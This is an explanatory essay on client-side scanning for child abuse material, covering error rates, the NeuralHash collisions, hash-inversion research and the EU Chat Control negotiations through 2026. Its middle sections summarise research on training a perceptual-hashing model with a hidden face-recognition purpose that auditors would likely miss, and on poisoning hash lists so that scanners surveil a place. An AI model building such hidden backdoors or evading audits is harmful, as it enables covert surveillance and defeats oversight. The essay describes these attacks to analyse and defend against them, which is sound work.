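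Better numbers may be coming. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish campaign blog, says that companies scanning under the EU's interim rules must publish their hits, error rates and false positives from 1 February 2027. The numbers will be easier to compare if the companies use the same definitions, which they did not last time. The Commission had adopted a standard form in November 2024, but the companies said it came too late to use.

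### Classifiers for new images

For new images, the Commission reports that developers can set accuracy "significantly above 90%". Its main example is a classifier from Thorn, an American non-profit that builds detection tools. Thorn indicated in 2021 that the classifier could reach 99% precision, and the Commission takes this to mean a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Precision and false positive rate are different measures, and one does not follow from the other. A precision of 99% means that one flag in a hundred is wrong, while a false positive rate of 0.1% means that the classifier flags one innocent image in a thousand. If the classifier catches 90% of prohibited images, then by the formula above, both figures can be true of the same test only if about one test image in ten is abuse material. The scanner in the opening example has the same 0.1% rate, but on a messaging service where one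 image in a million is abuse material, fewer than one in a thousand of its flags would be right.

The classifier would need a false positive rate of about one in 110 million for 99% of its flags on that service to be right. A company can lower the rate by flagging only the images the classifier scores highest, but the classifier then misses more abuse material. The Commission does not report how much Thorn's classifier misses at its 99% setting. A legal accuracy standard, such as the one UK law provides for, would also mean little without a stated base rate.

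False alarms make up the largest share of a classifier's flags when it scans everybody's messages, because prohibited material is rarest there. Classifiers are more useful where such material is more common. A company might run one only on accounts that other users have complained about, or police might use one to sort the files on a suspect's seized computer. If one file in ten on that computer were abuse material, Thorn's two figures could both be true, and the classifier would save officers a lot of work.

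### Grooming

NCMEC counted about 7,700 reports of grooming in the EU in 2022 and 106,000 in 2024, so demand for automatic detection is growing. Detection tools score each conversation on how likely it is to be grooming and pass the highest-scoring ones to human moderators.

Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported that its moderators confirmed 87% of the conversations its tool flagged. The Commission calls this an accuracy rate, but it is again precision. 87% is a good result for such a difficult task, likely for two reasons. Adults looking for children to groom may be more common on an app full of teenagers than on a general messenger, and Yubo can set its threshold high enough to flag only the clearest cases. The figure doesn't account for conversations the tool missed. It also depends on moderators' judgment, because courts haven't ruled on most of these conversations.

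The Commission also cites a 2025 review by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, which found that machine-learning methods could detect grooming with 92% accuracy. Accuracy here means the share of all conversations, innocent or not, that the program classifies correctly. This measure can be almost meaningless on real traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 were grooming, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. A program that misclassified 8% of ordinary conversations would wrongly flag about 80,000 in every million and correctly flag at most 100.

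Grooming detectors are thus much further from being accurate enough to report people automatically than image matching is. They may still be good enough to show the child a warning, as Levy and Robinson proposed, because a mistaken warning does not expose the conversation to anyone.

### Why German police set aside half the reports

Scanners seem to perform far worse in police figures than in the companies' own. The Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint press release by the interior ministry, the police and the government's commissioner on child abuse. The proportion was similar in 2023. Germany told the Commission that it had received 180,287 reports that year, and the Bundestag (2025), Germany's parliament,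 recorded 89,336 relevant ones. In June 2026 the BKA was still getting more than 500 reports a day, about half of which were not relevant, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026).

The other half, which Meister calls false reports, failed the BKA's test of whether a report points to an offence in German law. Critics often quote the figure as if scanners were wrong half the time, but a scanner's task is to find material that matches a list or a category, so a report can fail the BKA's test even though the scanner worked as intended. An American company may report a picture that is illegal in the United States, or that breaks its own rules, but is legal in Germany. Some reports also begin with a complaint from another user, with no scanner involved.

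Other countries' notes to the Commission support this reading. Sweden pointed out that some reports do not describe crimes under Swedish law and that several may concern the same user. Latvia said that only some of its reports contained signs of a connection with Latvia. Danish police received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, but the other 8,821 reports were not necessarily scanner errors.

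The German figure could also make scanners look better than they are. When a reviewer at Google rejects a false match, the item never reaches the BKA, so the police cannot count the mistake. We would need to know why the BKA set each report aside to work out how many were scanner errors, and the percentage doesn't include those reasons.

Austria's numbers are even less informative. A member of parliament asked the interior minister how many of NCMEC's reports the police had discarded after checking them. The minister's reply (Karner, 2026) gives the total number of reports for each year, including 21,830 for 2025, but not how many the police discarded.

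The legal distinction may matter less to the people concerned. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, told Meister that the irrelevant reports intrude on intimate privacy, especially that of minors. A teenager whose legal picture ends up with the police has lost her privacy whether the scanner made a mistake or worked as designed. The 48% is therefore a fair warning about how much lawful material companies pass on, though it is a poor estimate of technical error.

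### Making two pictures match on purpose

The rates so far describe accidental errors, but people can also cause errors deliberately, as they did with NeuralHash. Apple had put a copy of NeuralHash in iPhone software before it announced the scanner. In August 2021, about two weeks after the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted it and published instructions for running it on an ordinary computer. Within hours, the security researcher Cory Cornelius had posted a collision, meaning two different images with the same perceptual hash. One was a photo of a dog and the other was grey noise. Over the following weeks, other people made more pairs, some with natural-looking images.

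Accidental collisions also turned up, but they were rare. Brad Dwyer, who ran the computer vision company Roboflow, searched ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photos that researchers use to train image software. He found two pairs of unrelated pictures with identical hashes. One pair showed a nail and a ski, and the other showed an axe and a worm. Finding only two matches among roughly a trillion possible pairs supports Apple's view that NeuralHash seldom fails by chance.

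Apple replied that the extracted code was a generic version, not the one it intended to use. This was a weak reply, because the final version would also have had to run on every phone, where someone could have extracted it in the same way. A better reply would have been to point to the secret second hash on Apple's servers, which was already part of the design.

The second hash gives an innocent person considerable protection against planted pictures, because an attacker can test a doctored picture against NeuralHash as often as he likes but has no copy of the second hash program. The protection lasts only while that program stays secret, and because Apple never launched the system, nobody found out how well it would have worked against real attackers. A scanner that keeps its results on the phone has no server to make a second check, but a collision would then lead only to a mistaken warning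 or a blocked picture.

Extra checks can remove false flags but cannot recover what the first scan missed. Researchers have also found that people can deliberately evade these scanners.

### What a false flag costs

When a scanner that only blocks content wrongly flags a picture, the sender cannot send it and may never learn why. If the scanner reports what it flags, a company may close the sender's account and the police may open an investigation before anyone asks her for an explanation.

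Kashmir Hill reported one such case in *The New York Times* in August 2022. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. But Mark's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account, and Google's software flagged them. Google disabled the account two days after he took them. He lost years of emails and family photos. He also lost his phone number, which was provided by Google and which he needed to log in to other services.

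Mark appealed and explained about the doctor, but Google refused to restore the account. The San Francisco police obtained his search history, location records, messages and photos under a warrant. Their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still did not give the account back.

Mark's pictures were new, so they could not have been on any list of known abuse images, and hash matching alone would not have flagged them. The classifier correctly detected that they showed a child's genitals but could not determine why he had taken them. Google's human reviewers check such flags, and they upheld this one, so an error rate that counts only the flags reviewers reject would have counted this one as correct.

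Police checks can fail as well. In 2026 the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two YouTube videos that were legal. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that officers had evidently not looked at the videos and that the BKA admitted the mistake only after journalists asked about it.

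## Who decides what is searched for, and can anyone check?

A perfectly accurate scanner could still search for the wrong things. A phone checks photos by comparing strings of ones and zeros against a list, and nothing in a string shows whether it came from an abuse image or a protest photo. Whoever controls the list therefore decides what the scanner searches for. This is the central objection in *Bugs in our Pockets*, where Abelson and colleagues argue that only policy limits a scanner to abuse images, and that the public cannot check whether anyone follows the policy because the list has to stay secret.

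Keeping the list secret stops offenders from learning which pictures they can share undetected, but it also protects anyone who tampers with the list. A government looking for dissidents might only need to add pictures of protest leaders. It could order the change openly, or bribe, threaten or hack someone at the curator or at the company that distributes the list.

### Would anyone really extend the search?

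Abelson and colleagues expect that once a scanner exists, people will find reasons to expand its use. Courts might order companies to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners might then sue to make them block pirated material too. But the possibility of extending a scanner does not prove that anyone would do it, so what happened with earlier systems matters.

The clearest case is Green Dam, a program that China required on every PC sold in the country from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam seems to have had this second purpose from the start, so it is better evidence that governments hide what a scanner does than that scanners search for more over time.

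Other extensions of scanning have been public. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, note that companies that scan content on their servers now look for terrorist recruitment material and non-consensual pornography as well as CSAM. Many people would welcome both additions.

Abelson and colleagues doubt that Apple could have kept its promise not to extend its list, because it had given in to governments before. It had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store.

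Abelson and colleagues, however, cite one example of a system with a properly limited purpose, the software that stops scanners and photocopiers from copying banknotes. Its target is narrow and fixed, whereas a client-side scanner needs a new list every time a curator confirms new images.

The evidence suggests that a government with few legal limits would probably extend a scanner to political material. It also suggests that in democracies, scanning would be extended openly, by law or company policy, to other material that most people also want removed. None of these cases involves a democratic government secretly adding political pictures to a list of abuse images, but such an addition would be hard to discover, so the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

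### A hashing program that also recognises a face

Someone who controls the hashing program can give it a second purpose. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained models that detected copies of listed images and also recognised the face of one chosen person.

To train an ordinary hashing model, developers make two edited copies of each photo. They adjust the model until copies of the same photo get similar fingerprints and different photos get different ones. Jain and colleagues added 100 photos of their target person and labelled them all as copies of each other. They also added photos of many other people, but labelled each as a separate picture, even when two showed the same person. The model therefore learned to group photos of the target without learning to recognise faces in general.

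They trained ten such models, each for a different target. The typical model flagged 67% of new photos of its target, compared with about 1% for ordinary models. It was just as good at its official task, since both kinds of model found about 49% of the edited copies in the test, and about 90% of the matches they reported were correct. A single model trained to recognise all ten people still flagged about 51% of new photos of them.

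The attack also needs an entry on the list. One entry is enough, because the model gives all portraits of the same person nearly the same fingerprint, whereas listing a hundred portraits would look suspicious. The attacker takes an illegal image and makes tiny changes until it has the target's fingerprint. Jain and colleagues showed that this works, using photos of dogs in place of illegal images. A curator who inspected the altered image would see abuse material and would be right to list it.

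This attacker needs a lot of power, because he has to supply the hashing program and see the photos it flags. Apple wrote NeuralHash itself, and its reviewers would have noticed ordinary portraits where they expected abuse images. The attack is more realistic if a government supplies the program and the matches go straight to an official body.

The attack was also easier to hide because the experimental system made so many mistakes. With a list of a million images, it flagged about 2,800 of every million innocent pictures, roughly 90,000 times the rate Apple measured for NeuralHash. Adding the target to the list raised that rate by only about 0.3 per million, which nobody would notice. In a system as accurate as Apple's, an extra 0.3 per million would be about ten times the normal number of false flags, and a company that kept good records might well spot it. Stricter matching did not stop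 the attack, however, and the models still flagged about 66% of the target's photos at the strictest setting Jain and colleagues tried.

### Why an inspector would probably miss it

If a government let outside experts test the hashing model and examine the list of fingerprints, they would find that the model doesn't flag faces in general and, for almost everyone, doesn't match different photos of the same person. They could also compare the model's internal activity on pictures with and without faces, but Jain and colleagues found no noticeable difference.

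The experts could easily find the second purpose if they had photos of the target, because the model would flag far too many of them. But they would have to know whom to look for. Jain and colleagues therefore call the purpose hidden but do not claim that it is undetectable.

Experts can fail to find a backdoor even in ordinary software. Abelson and colleagues retell a story about Robert Morris, chief scientist at a computer security centre run by America's National Security Agency, who was certain that his agency could find any backdoor in a program of under 10,000 lines. James Gosler, of Sandia National Laboratories, gave him one of under 3,000 lines, and Morris's best team could not find what Gosler had hidden in it. A modern hashing model is even harder to inspect, because it contains millions of numbers that no programmer wrote and that have no individual meaning.

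Outsiders may be able to check a model better by repeating its training than by inspecting the result. Jain and colleagues trained the copy-detection part of their models on a million ordinary pictures that Facebook had released for research. A developer who did the same could publish the pictures and the procedure, and outsiders could check whether they got the same model. Developers cannot do this with a classifier for new abuse images, because its training pictures are illegal to share.

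### Turning visitors' phones into cameras

Hooda and colleagues studied an attacker who changes only the list and leaves the hashing program alone. The attacker wants to watch a place, such as a room in an art gallery, through the photos visitors take there.

The attacker first collects pictures of the place, from Instagram or by filming it himself, and creates variations on them with software. He then picks a limited set of fingerprints that together come close to the fingerprints of as many of these pictures as possible. Finally, he alters illegal images until each has one of the chosen fingerprints, and submits them to the curator. When the fingerprint of a visitor's photo is close enough to one of these, her phone flags the photo and the attacker sees it.

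Hooda and colleagues tested this at four tourist sites and in two rooms, with photos of animals standing in for illegal images. They added 5,000 poisoned entries to a list of 100,000, and tried both NeuralHash and PDQ, a perceptual hash from Facebook. The table shows the share of visitors' photos that the system flagged.

| Place | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Room 2 | 85% | 59% |
| Room 1 | 57% | 29% |
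| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 40% | 18% |
| Stonehenge | 37% | 41% |
| Lennon Wall, Prague | 28% | 38% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 23% | 31% |

The rooms gave the best results with NeuralHash because the attacker could film them thoroughly. The attack was less effective when the furniture had moved, the lights had changed or people were in the picture. With NeuralHash, the system flagged 65% of pictures with nobody in them, 22% when a person filled a quarter of the frame, and none when a person filled much more than a third. The attacker would miss most selfies. But if the system also reported whose phone had taken each picture, he would still learn who had been there.

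These numbers come from a much looser system than Apple's. It counted two fingerprints as a match even if they differed in nine of NeuralHash's 96 bits, while Apple required all 96 to agree. The looser rule flagged about 1% of innocent pictures. On a service carrying 10 billion items a day, that would mean about 100 million false flags, which would make the system unworkable.

Stricter matching would greatly reduce the surveillance risk, but the scanner would miss more altered copies of illegal images. Hooda and colleagues estimate that with NeuralHash, a setting strict enough to prevent surveillance would cut detection of moderately edited images from 40% to 2%. A company that loosened its scanner to catch more edited images would also make surveillance easier.

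The 5,000 poisoned entries made up 5% of the list in the experiment, but the attacker needs enough entries to cover the place, whatever their share of the list. Jain and colleagues cite a report that NCMEC's list has more than 5 million entries, of which 5,000 would be less than 0.1%. It would still be hard for the attacker to get 5,000 different illegal images past the curator without attracting attention.

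### Could a curator publish the fingerprints?

If curators published their fingerprints, a journalist could compute the fingerprint of a famous protest photo and check whether it was on the list. But publication would also help offenders, and it could harm the people in the pictures, because a fingerprint reveals something about its source image. Neal Krawetz, whose analysis Abelson and colleagues cite, turned PhotoDNA fingerprints into grey thumbnails 26 pixels wide, some of which were clear enough to identify a person.

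Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues did something similar in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) with four kinds of perceptual hash, including PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. They computed the fingerprints of 1,000 celebrity photos and trained a neural network to reconstruct each photo from its fingerprint. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. When given the fingerprint of a photo not used in training, the network produced a face that often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape.

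A NeuralHash is only 12 bytes long, far too short to store a portrait. The network fills in the missing detail from what it learned about faces in general, so the result is partly a guess. Hawkes and colleagues also measured their success by comparing the fingerprints of the original and rebuilt pictures, which agreed on 60% to 75% of their bits on average. Two unrelated fingerprints would agree on about half their bits by chance, so those scores are less impressive than they look. The sample pictures are better evidence, although they show only faces.

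Even a rough likeness matters when the picture shows abuse. NCMEC runs a service called Take It Down for people worried about sexual images taken of them when they were under 18. The user's device computes a PDQ fingerprint and sends only that, and companies such as Instagram and TikTok then look for matches. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports. Its website assured users that nobody could recreate an image from the fingerprint. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice that year to say their results contradicted this, but received no reply. They recommend guarding fingerprints almost as carefully as the images, and comparing them through private set intersection instead of sending them openly.

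A readable list on every phone would put victims at risk. Apple avoided this by encrypting its list, but the encryption would also have stopped a journalist from checking whether a protest photo was on it.

### A new target for attackers

A scanner has to read private content and accept regular updates from outside, which makes it useful to an attacker who can take it over. Green Dam had a programming flaw that let any website the user visited take control of the PC.

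How much damage a flaw can do depends on where the scanner runs. If it runs inside one messaging app, it can access little outside that app, but people can avoid it by switching to another. If it runs in the operating system, it can monitor every app, and an attacker who took it over could copy files, record passwords or turn on the microphone. Apple chose a design between these two, with limited access to the rest of the phone. Abelson and colleagues think this made an attack like the one on Green Dam much less likely.

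Phone makers already install privileged software and update it over the internet. A criminal who took over Apple's update system could do enormous harm whether or not iPhones had a scanner. A scanner adds risk by introducing new code, which may contain flaws, and new outsiders, such as curators, whose mistakes can affect every phone. The added risk would be larger if a government or its contractors wrote the code. It would also be larger on Android phones, because many makers stop fixing security flaws in models they no longer sell.

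Scanners that only warn the user or block a picture carry this risk too, because they also need access to private content. But they have no built-in channel for sending that content to someone else.

### Apple's two-government rule

Apple required every entry to come from child-safety organisations under two different governments, intending to stop any single government from choosing what the scanner looked for. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple also promised to publish a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the whole encrypted list with each version of its operating system. An owner could have compared the published hash with the one on her phone. The two would have differed if Apple had sent a special list to one dissident, or to everyone in one country.

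This protects well against secretly singling someone out, but it doesn't show what the entries are. To check them, someone would have to compare Apple's list with the lists from the child-safety organisations. Apple suggested an outside auditor could do this but, according to Abelson and colleagues, had not named one.

The two-government rule was also only Apple's policy, which Apple could change or a government could force it to change. Two governments may also want to search for the same content. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus both submitted the same fingerprints. Apple could reject them, but it would then be deciding which governments count toward the rule.

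A poisoned image could get past the rule even if every curator were honest. If an attacker sent the same altered abuse image to organisations in two countries, both might list it in good faith, because it would show genuine abuse. Apple's second hash and its human reviewers would then have to catch the innocent photos that matched the image.

### Replacing promises with proofs

Cryptographers have since tried to replace some of Apple's promises with proofs that anyone can check. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three such proofs in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*. Kulshrestha and Mayer had earlier built the Princeton scanner and warned against using it.

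One of the checks lets outside groups certify that they have approved the list, and users can verify the certificate without seeing the entries. Phones could then test whether Apple had followed its two-government rule. Another lets the company prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, so a newspaper could ask about its photo of a protest. The third ensures that users eventually learn about false matches on their own content.

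The proof about a particular picture is the most useful against political censorship, because it doesn't depend on trusting the curators. But someone has to ask about the right picture. The proof would have exposed the poisoned lists in Hooda and colleagues' experiment only if someone had thought to ask about photos of that room. Scheffler and colleagues themselves say that technology alone cannot fully resolve the problem of trust in the list.

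A more ambitious approach makes it mathematically impossible to open anything that is not on an approved list. The proofs in Apple's protocol limited how many entries the list could have, but not which images they came from. *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*, by Bartusek, Garg and colleagues, found a gap in the security proof that allowed a dishonest server to hide far more entries in the list than an honest one could use. The paper closed the gap and added a rule about which entries the company may include.

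In one design, an authority such as NCMEC fixes a list of approved items and reveals only how many there are. The company builds its encryption key from its own list, and every phone can check that this list contains nothing outside the approved one, without learning what is on either. If several authorities take part, the company can be limited to items that all of them have approved. To get an innocent picture onto the list, an attacker would then have to control the company and every authority when the company creates the key.

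Bartusek and colleagues use this to trace who first sent an illegal picture. Each message carries its original sender's encrypted identity and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the identity is genuine and reveals nothing else. When a recipient reports a message, the company can decrypt the identity only if the picture is on the list. The scheme adds about 3.5 kilobytes to each message, less than 1% of the size of a typical image, and the extra computation increases delivery time by about 15%.

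This system depends on recipients' reports, so it would not find two offenders who willingly exchange pictures. The same kind of encryption could in principle lock vouchers like Apple's, so the company would need no report. But the sender's phone encrypts her identity using the current list, so if a curator adds the picture to the list a week later, it stays untraceable. *Mild Asymmetric Message Franking* (2024) offers a design that also works retrospectively.

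### Checking the matches instead of the list

All of these designs still rely on whoever approves the list. In *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out that a dishonest regulator could add innocent messages to the list, and that an honest one could not easily prove its honesty because it cannot show anyone the entries.

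Wang and colleagues propose having someone review the matches. Several recipients must first report a message. A regulator then checks it against a secret list, and a separate moderator reads the message and decides whether it is illegal. The messaging company can find out who sent it only after that. The sender's identity is encrypted in several layers, and each of these bodies can remove only its own layer. They prove that innocent messages stay untraceable as long as any one participant is honest, even if all the others work together against the sender.

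An innocent entry does no harm in this system until it matches something, and the moderator would then see an innocent message. The system also handles poisoned images better than approving the list in advance does, because the moderator looks at what the sender sent. The drawbacks are that another person reads private messages and that the system cannot find anything recipients do not report.

### Proof that the right people approved it

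A system can have a flaw even if a proof about one part of it is valid. Canetti and colleagues found a flaw in Apple's design that, to their knowledge, nobody had discussed publicly. It arises if Apple stores photos using convergent encryption, which turns identical files into identical ciphertexts so that the company needs to keep only one copy. Someone with a listed image could encrypt it and look for the same ciphertext on the server. This could reveal which users had the image, even if they had far fewer than 30 matches.

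Similarly, an authority that approves an image has not approved everything that matches it, because the authority looks at the picture and the phone compares only fingerprints. In both the face-recognition and the surveillance experiments, every picture the attacker submitted would have looked illegal to a curator, so even a mathematically perfect certificate of approval would not have stopped either attack. Repeating the training of the hashing model and reviewing the matches are better protections, but both depend on people doing the work honestly.

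Mathematical proofs can therefore show that everyone has the same list, that named organisations have approved it, that the company can open only content that matches it, and that a particular photo is not on it. These proofs improve on Apple's promises and would make it much harder for one company or curator to secretly change what is searched for.

No proof can establish that the list is just. Kamara and colleagues note that even the legal definition of CSAM differs between countries, so people have to decide what belongs on the list before anyone can prove that it contains nothing else. The value of an approval also depends on who gives it. If one government controls all the approving organisations, the list could contain a photo of a protest even if every proof is valid.

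## What has the EU tried to require?

Apple could drop its scanner because, as an American judge later found, no law required it to search for CSAM. In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to create such a duty in Europe. Its draft becomes law only if the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the 27 national governments vote, agree on a text. As of 5 December 2026 they have not agreed. Their negotiators have provisionally accepted that no company should have to scan end-to-end encrypted messages. They now argue mainly about whether companies may search everyone's unencrypted messages or only those of suspects.

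### The detection order

Some companies already searched for abuse material voluntarily, but the European Commission thought the results too uneven. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) notes that a handful of companies sent the vast majority of reports, while a significant number took no action. Several governments had also begun writing their own laws, so companies faced different rules in different countries.

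The Commission's main instrument was the detection order, which would have required a service to search for abuse material. A company would first have had to assess how likely offenders were to use its service and take steps to reduce the risk. If a significant risk remained, an authority in the country where the company was based could seek an order. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) explain that the national authority had to request the order from a court or another independent authority.

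According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, granting an order required both evidence of a significant risk that people would use the service for child sexual abuse and reasons that outweighed the order's negative consequences for everyone affected. An order could last up to two years for images and one year for grooming.

Orders could go to companies that store users' files and to messaging and email services, and could cover known material, new material and grooming. A new EU Centre would have built the databases that companies had to use, giving it great influence over what compulsory scanners in the EU detected. It would also have received the companies' reports, removed obvious false positives and passed the rest to Europol and national police.

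Although the Commission called these measures targeted, an order applied to a service rather than a person. If offenders used the same messenger as the woman with the dog photo, the company might have had to scan her photo along with everyone else's.

### Why an order meant scanning on the phone

The Commission's draft did not prescribe client-side scanning. It left the choice of technology to each company and stated that the law should not be read as encouraging or discouraging any particular technology, including end-to-end encryption. But a company that received an order still had to find abuse material, and the Bundestag's research service points out that server-side scanning works only without end-to-end encryption.

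A company with end-to-end encryption could have complied by giving up the encryption, building in a secret way around it, or checking messages on the phone before encrypting them. Only the last option would have left the encryption itself in place, so in practice an order to WhatsApp or Signal would have required the company to install a client-side scanner.

To close this gap, Christian Doleschal, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed replacing the neutral wording with a guarantee that nothing in the law would compromise the integrity and confidentiality of end-to-end encryption (*71 Amendments of Christian DOLESCHAL related to 2022/0155(COD)*).

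### Parliament limits the search to suspects

Parliament settled its negotiating position in November 2023. It kept compulsory detection orders but required a judge to issue them. Orders could target only individual users or a specific group, such as the subscribers to one channel, and only if there was reason to suspect them of a link with abuse material. The orders could cover known and new images but not grooming. The position excluded communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied" (quoted in Council of the EU, 2026).

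The verb tenses in that clause matter because someone could argue that a message is not encrypted when a client-side scanner reads it. Read literally, "will be" covers a scan before encryption and "has been" covers a scan after decryption.

Parliament took this position after months of warnings that a general search would be illegal and would not work well. The most influential legal warning came from the Council's own lawyers in April 2023. The best-known technical warning came in July 2023, when more than 300 security researchers and academics signed an open letter against the proposal, according to *Open letter* (2023) by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups.

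### Three years of failed compromises in the Council

The governments took two years longer. In replies to a leaked Council of the EU survey, Belgium said its motto was "security through encryption and despite encryption" and favoured leaving end-to-end encryption out of the law. Other governments wanted to search encrypted messages. *EU Member States Still Cannot Agree About End-to-End Encryption* (Pfefferkorn, 2023) describes the disagreement.

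Governments take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the chair drafts the compromises. Belgium, which held the chair in the first half of 2024, proposed "upload moderation", under which an app would ask users to consent to scanning of their pictures, videos and links. Anyone who refused could still send text, but not pictures, videos or links. Scanning was optional only in a narrow sense, because a messenger that cannot send a photo is of little use to most people. The Global Encryption Coalition's *Joint Statement on the dangers of the May 2024 Council* (2024) called on ministers to reject the proposal, along with every other form of client-side scanning. Belgium did not find enough votes for the proposal.

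Hungary then tried limiting compulsory searches to known material, which would have avoided the much higher error rates of classifiers. But a company would still have needed a scanner on the phone to search encrypted messages, and the draft failed too. Poland, which held the Council presidency next, suggested making scanning voluntary. That failed as well, because too many governments still wanted detection orders.

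In July 2025 Denmark revived a proposal for compulsory scanning, including on encrypted services. Its draft covered images and web links but not text or audio, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. The draft limited companies to officially approved technologies and included extra safeguards for end-to-end encryption, according to a Council of the EU paper on it.

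Four or more governments representing over 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. Breyer, in *‘Danger to Democracy’*, counted 14 governments in favour of the Danish draft in September 2025, seven against and six undecided. The seven opponents, which included Poland and the Netherlands, had about a fifth of the population. Germany has almost another fifth, so its vote could decide whether the draft passed. Its government publicly opposed compulsory scanning that autumn, and Denmark dropped the idea.

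Denmark gave its reasons in a note to the other governments, which Agence Europe reported. Denmark wrote that opposition concerned only the duty to detect, because of fears for users' rights and cybersecurity, and that some governments also doubted that reliable technology existed. It proposed deleting that duty and making the existing exemption for voluntary scanning permanent.

The ambassadors adopted this as the Council's position on 26 November 2025. Compulsory scanning still had supporters. *LEWP Meeting 12 November 2025* (2025), a leaked German record of a working group, notes that a review clause kept detection orders possible for later. Hungary also told the group that it would not accept a ban on voluntary scanning in encrypted services. In December, Magnus Brunner, the commissioner in charge, told Parliament that he was disappointed with the Council's version and preferred Parliament's,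 as Paulic reported for Agence Europe. He apparently thought a law with compulsory orders against a few people would achieve more than a law with none.

### The scientists' letters

After the first letter in July 2023, others followed in 2024 and 2025, each in response to a new draft. Some 500 researchers from 34 countries signed the one against the Danish text. Their first main claim was that any detection on the phone undermines what end-to-end encryption is supposed to guarantee, however the scanner works. The second was that no known method could check the messages of hundreds of millions of people without making far too many mistakes, and that offenders could easily evade it.

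The claim about mistakes is much stronger for classifiers than for hash matching. In a 2023 Euronews reply to Ylva Johansson, then the commissioner, some of the scientists wrote that reliable detection of new material and grooming would not be feasible for decades. That forecast looks rash given how quickly image and language models have improved since then, but even a much better classifier would still face the base-rate problem.

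The Phoenix 11, a group of people whose childhood abuse was recorded and shared, answered the first letter with *We Are Those Children*, objecting that, as far as they could tell, the scientists had not consulted any survivors. This does not rebut the technical claims, but the scientists also judged in their letters whether the benefits of scanning would outweigh its drawbacks, and survivors have at least as much to say about that as cryptographers.

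In November 2025, leading security experts warned against the voluntary version too, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*. Their opposition was therefore not only about protecting encryption.

### The interim rules lapse and return

Companies in the EU need legal permission to scan even unencrypted messages voluntarily. Since December 2020, the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, has covered messaging apps and webmail as well as telephone companies. A temporary 2021 law, nicknamed Chat Control 1, exempted companies from parts of the directive when they search for abuse material. A permanent law, nicknamed Chat Control 2, is still under negotiation.

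The exemption was due to end on 3 April 2026. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress note from June, describes the failed attempt to extend it. The Commission asked for two more years, and the governments agreed. On 11 March Parliament voted to narrow the exemption considerably. Two rounds of talks failed within days, and Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March. Cyprus, then chairing the Council, complained that Parliament's changes would have made the measure ineffective, Agence Europe reported.

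So the exemption expired. Meister (2026) writes in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that some large companies kept scanning, although this had been illegal since April at the latest.

The governments then took the text that Parliament had rejected, adopted it as their formal position, and sent it back for a second reading. The Council's own note called this procedure unprecedented. Parliament can reject a proposal at first reading with a simple majority of the votes cast, but at second reading it needs a majority of all its members, or 361 votes, to reject or amend the Council's position. If it does neither, the Council's text stands.

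In July 2026, the law passed even though members voted 314 to 276 to reject it, according to figures from Breyer in the blog post *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. Rejection needed 361 votes, 47 more than it received. An amendment limiting scanning to suspects identified by a court also fell short of the required number, with 322 votes for and 255 against.

An amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted communications did get enough votes. The Council accepted Parliament's changes on 23 July 2026, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). France voted in favour but recorded its "serious concern" about the exclusion, whose wording it considered very broad. It also asked the others not to pre-empt an expert group on encryption, which was due to propose a technological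 roadmap to the Commission in November.

The result is Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which applies until 3 April 2028. Audio communications are also exempt, according to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*. Breyer calls the encryption exemption symbolic because companies do not scan encrypted messages anyway. That is true today, but the exemption also means that a company that wanted to put a reporting scanner in an encrypted messenger could not use this law to justify it.

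### Is a general search legal?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private communications and personal data. Any restriction of these rights must preserve their essence and be proportionate to its aim. If a law destroys the essence of a right, courts strike it down without weighing its benefits. The legal dispute is therefore partly about whether courts can weigh child protection against the loss of privacy at all.

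In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A University of Amsterdam study, *Fundamental rights assessment of the framework for detection orders*, concludes from the court's case law that indiscriminate analysis of confidential communications affects the essence of that right.

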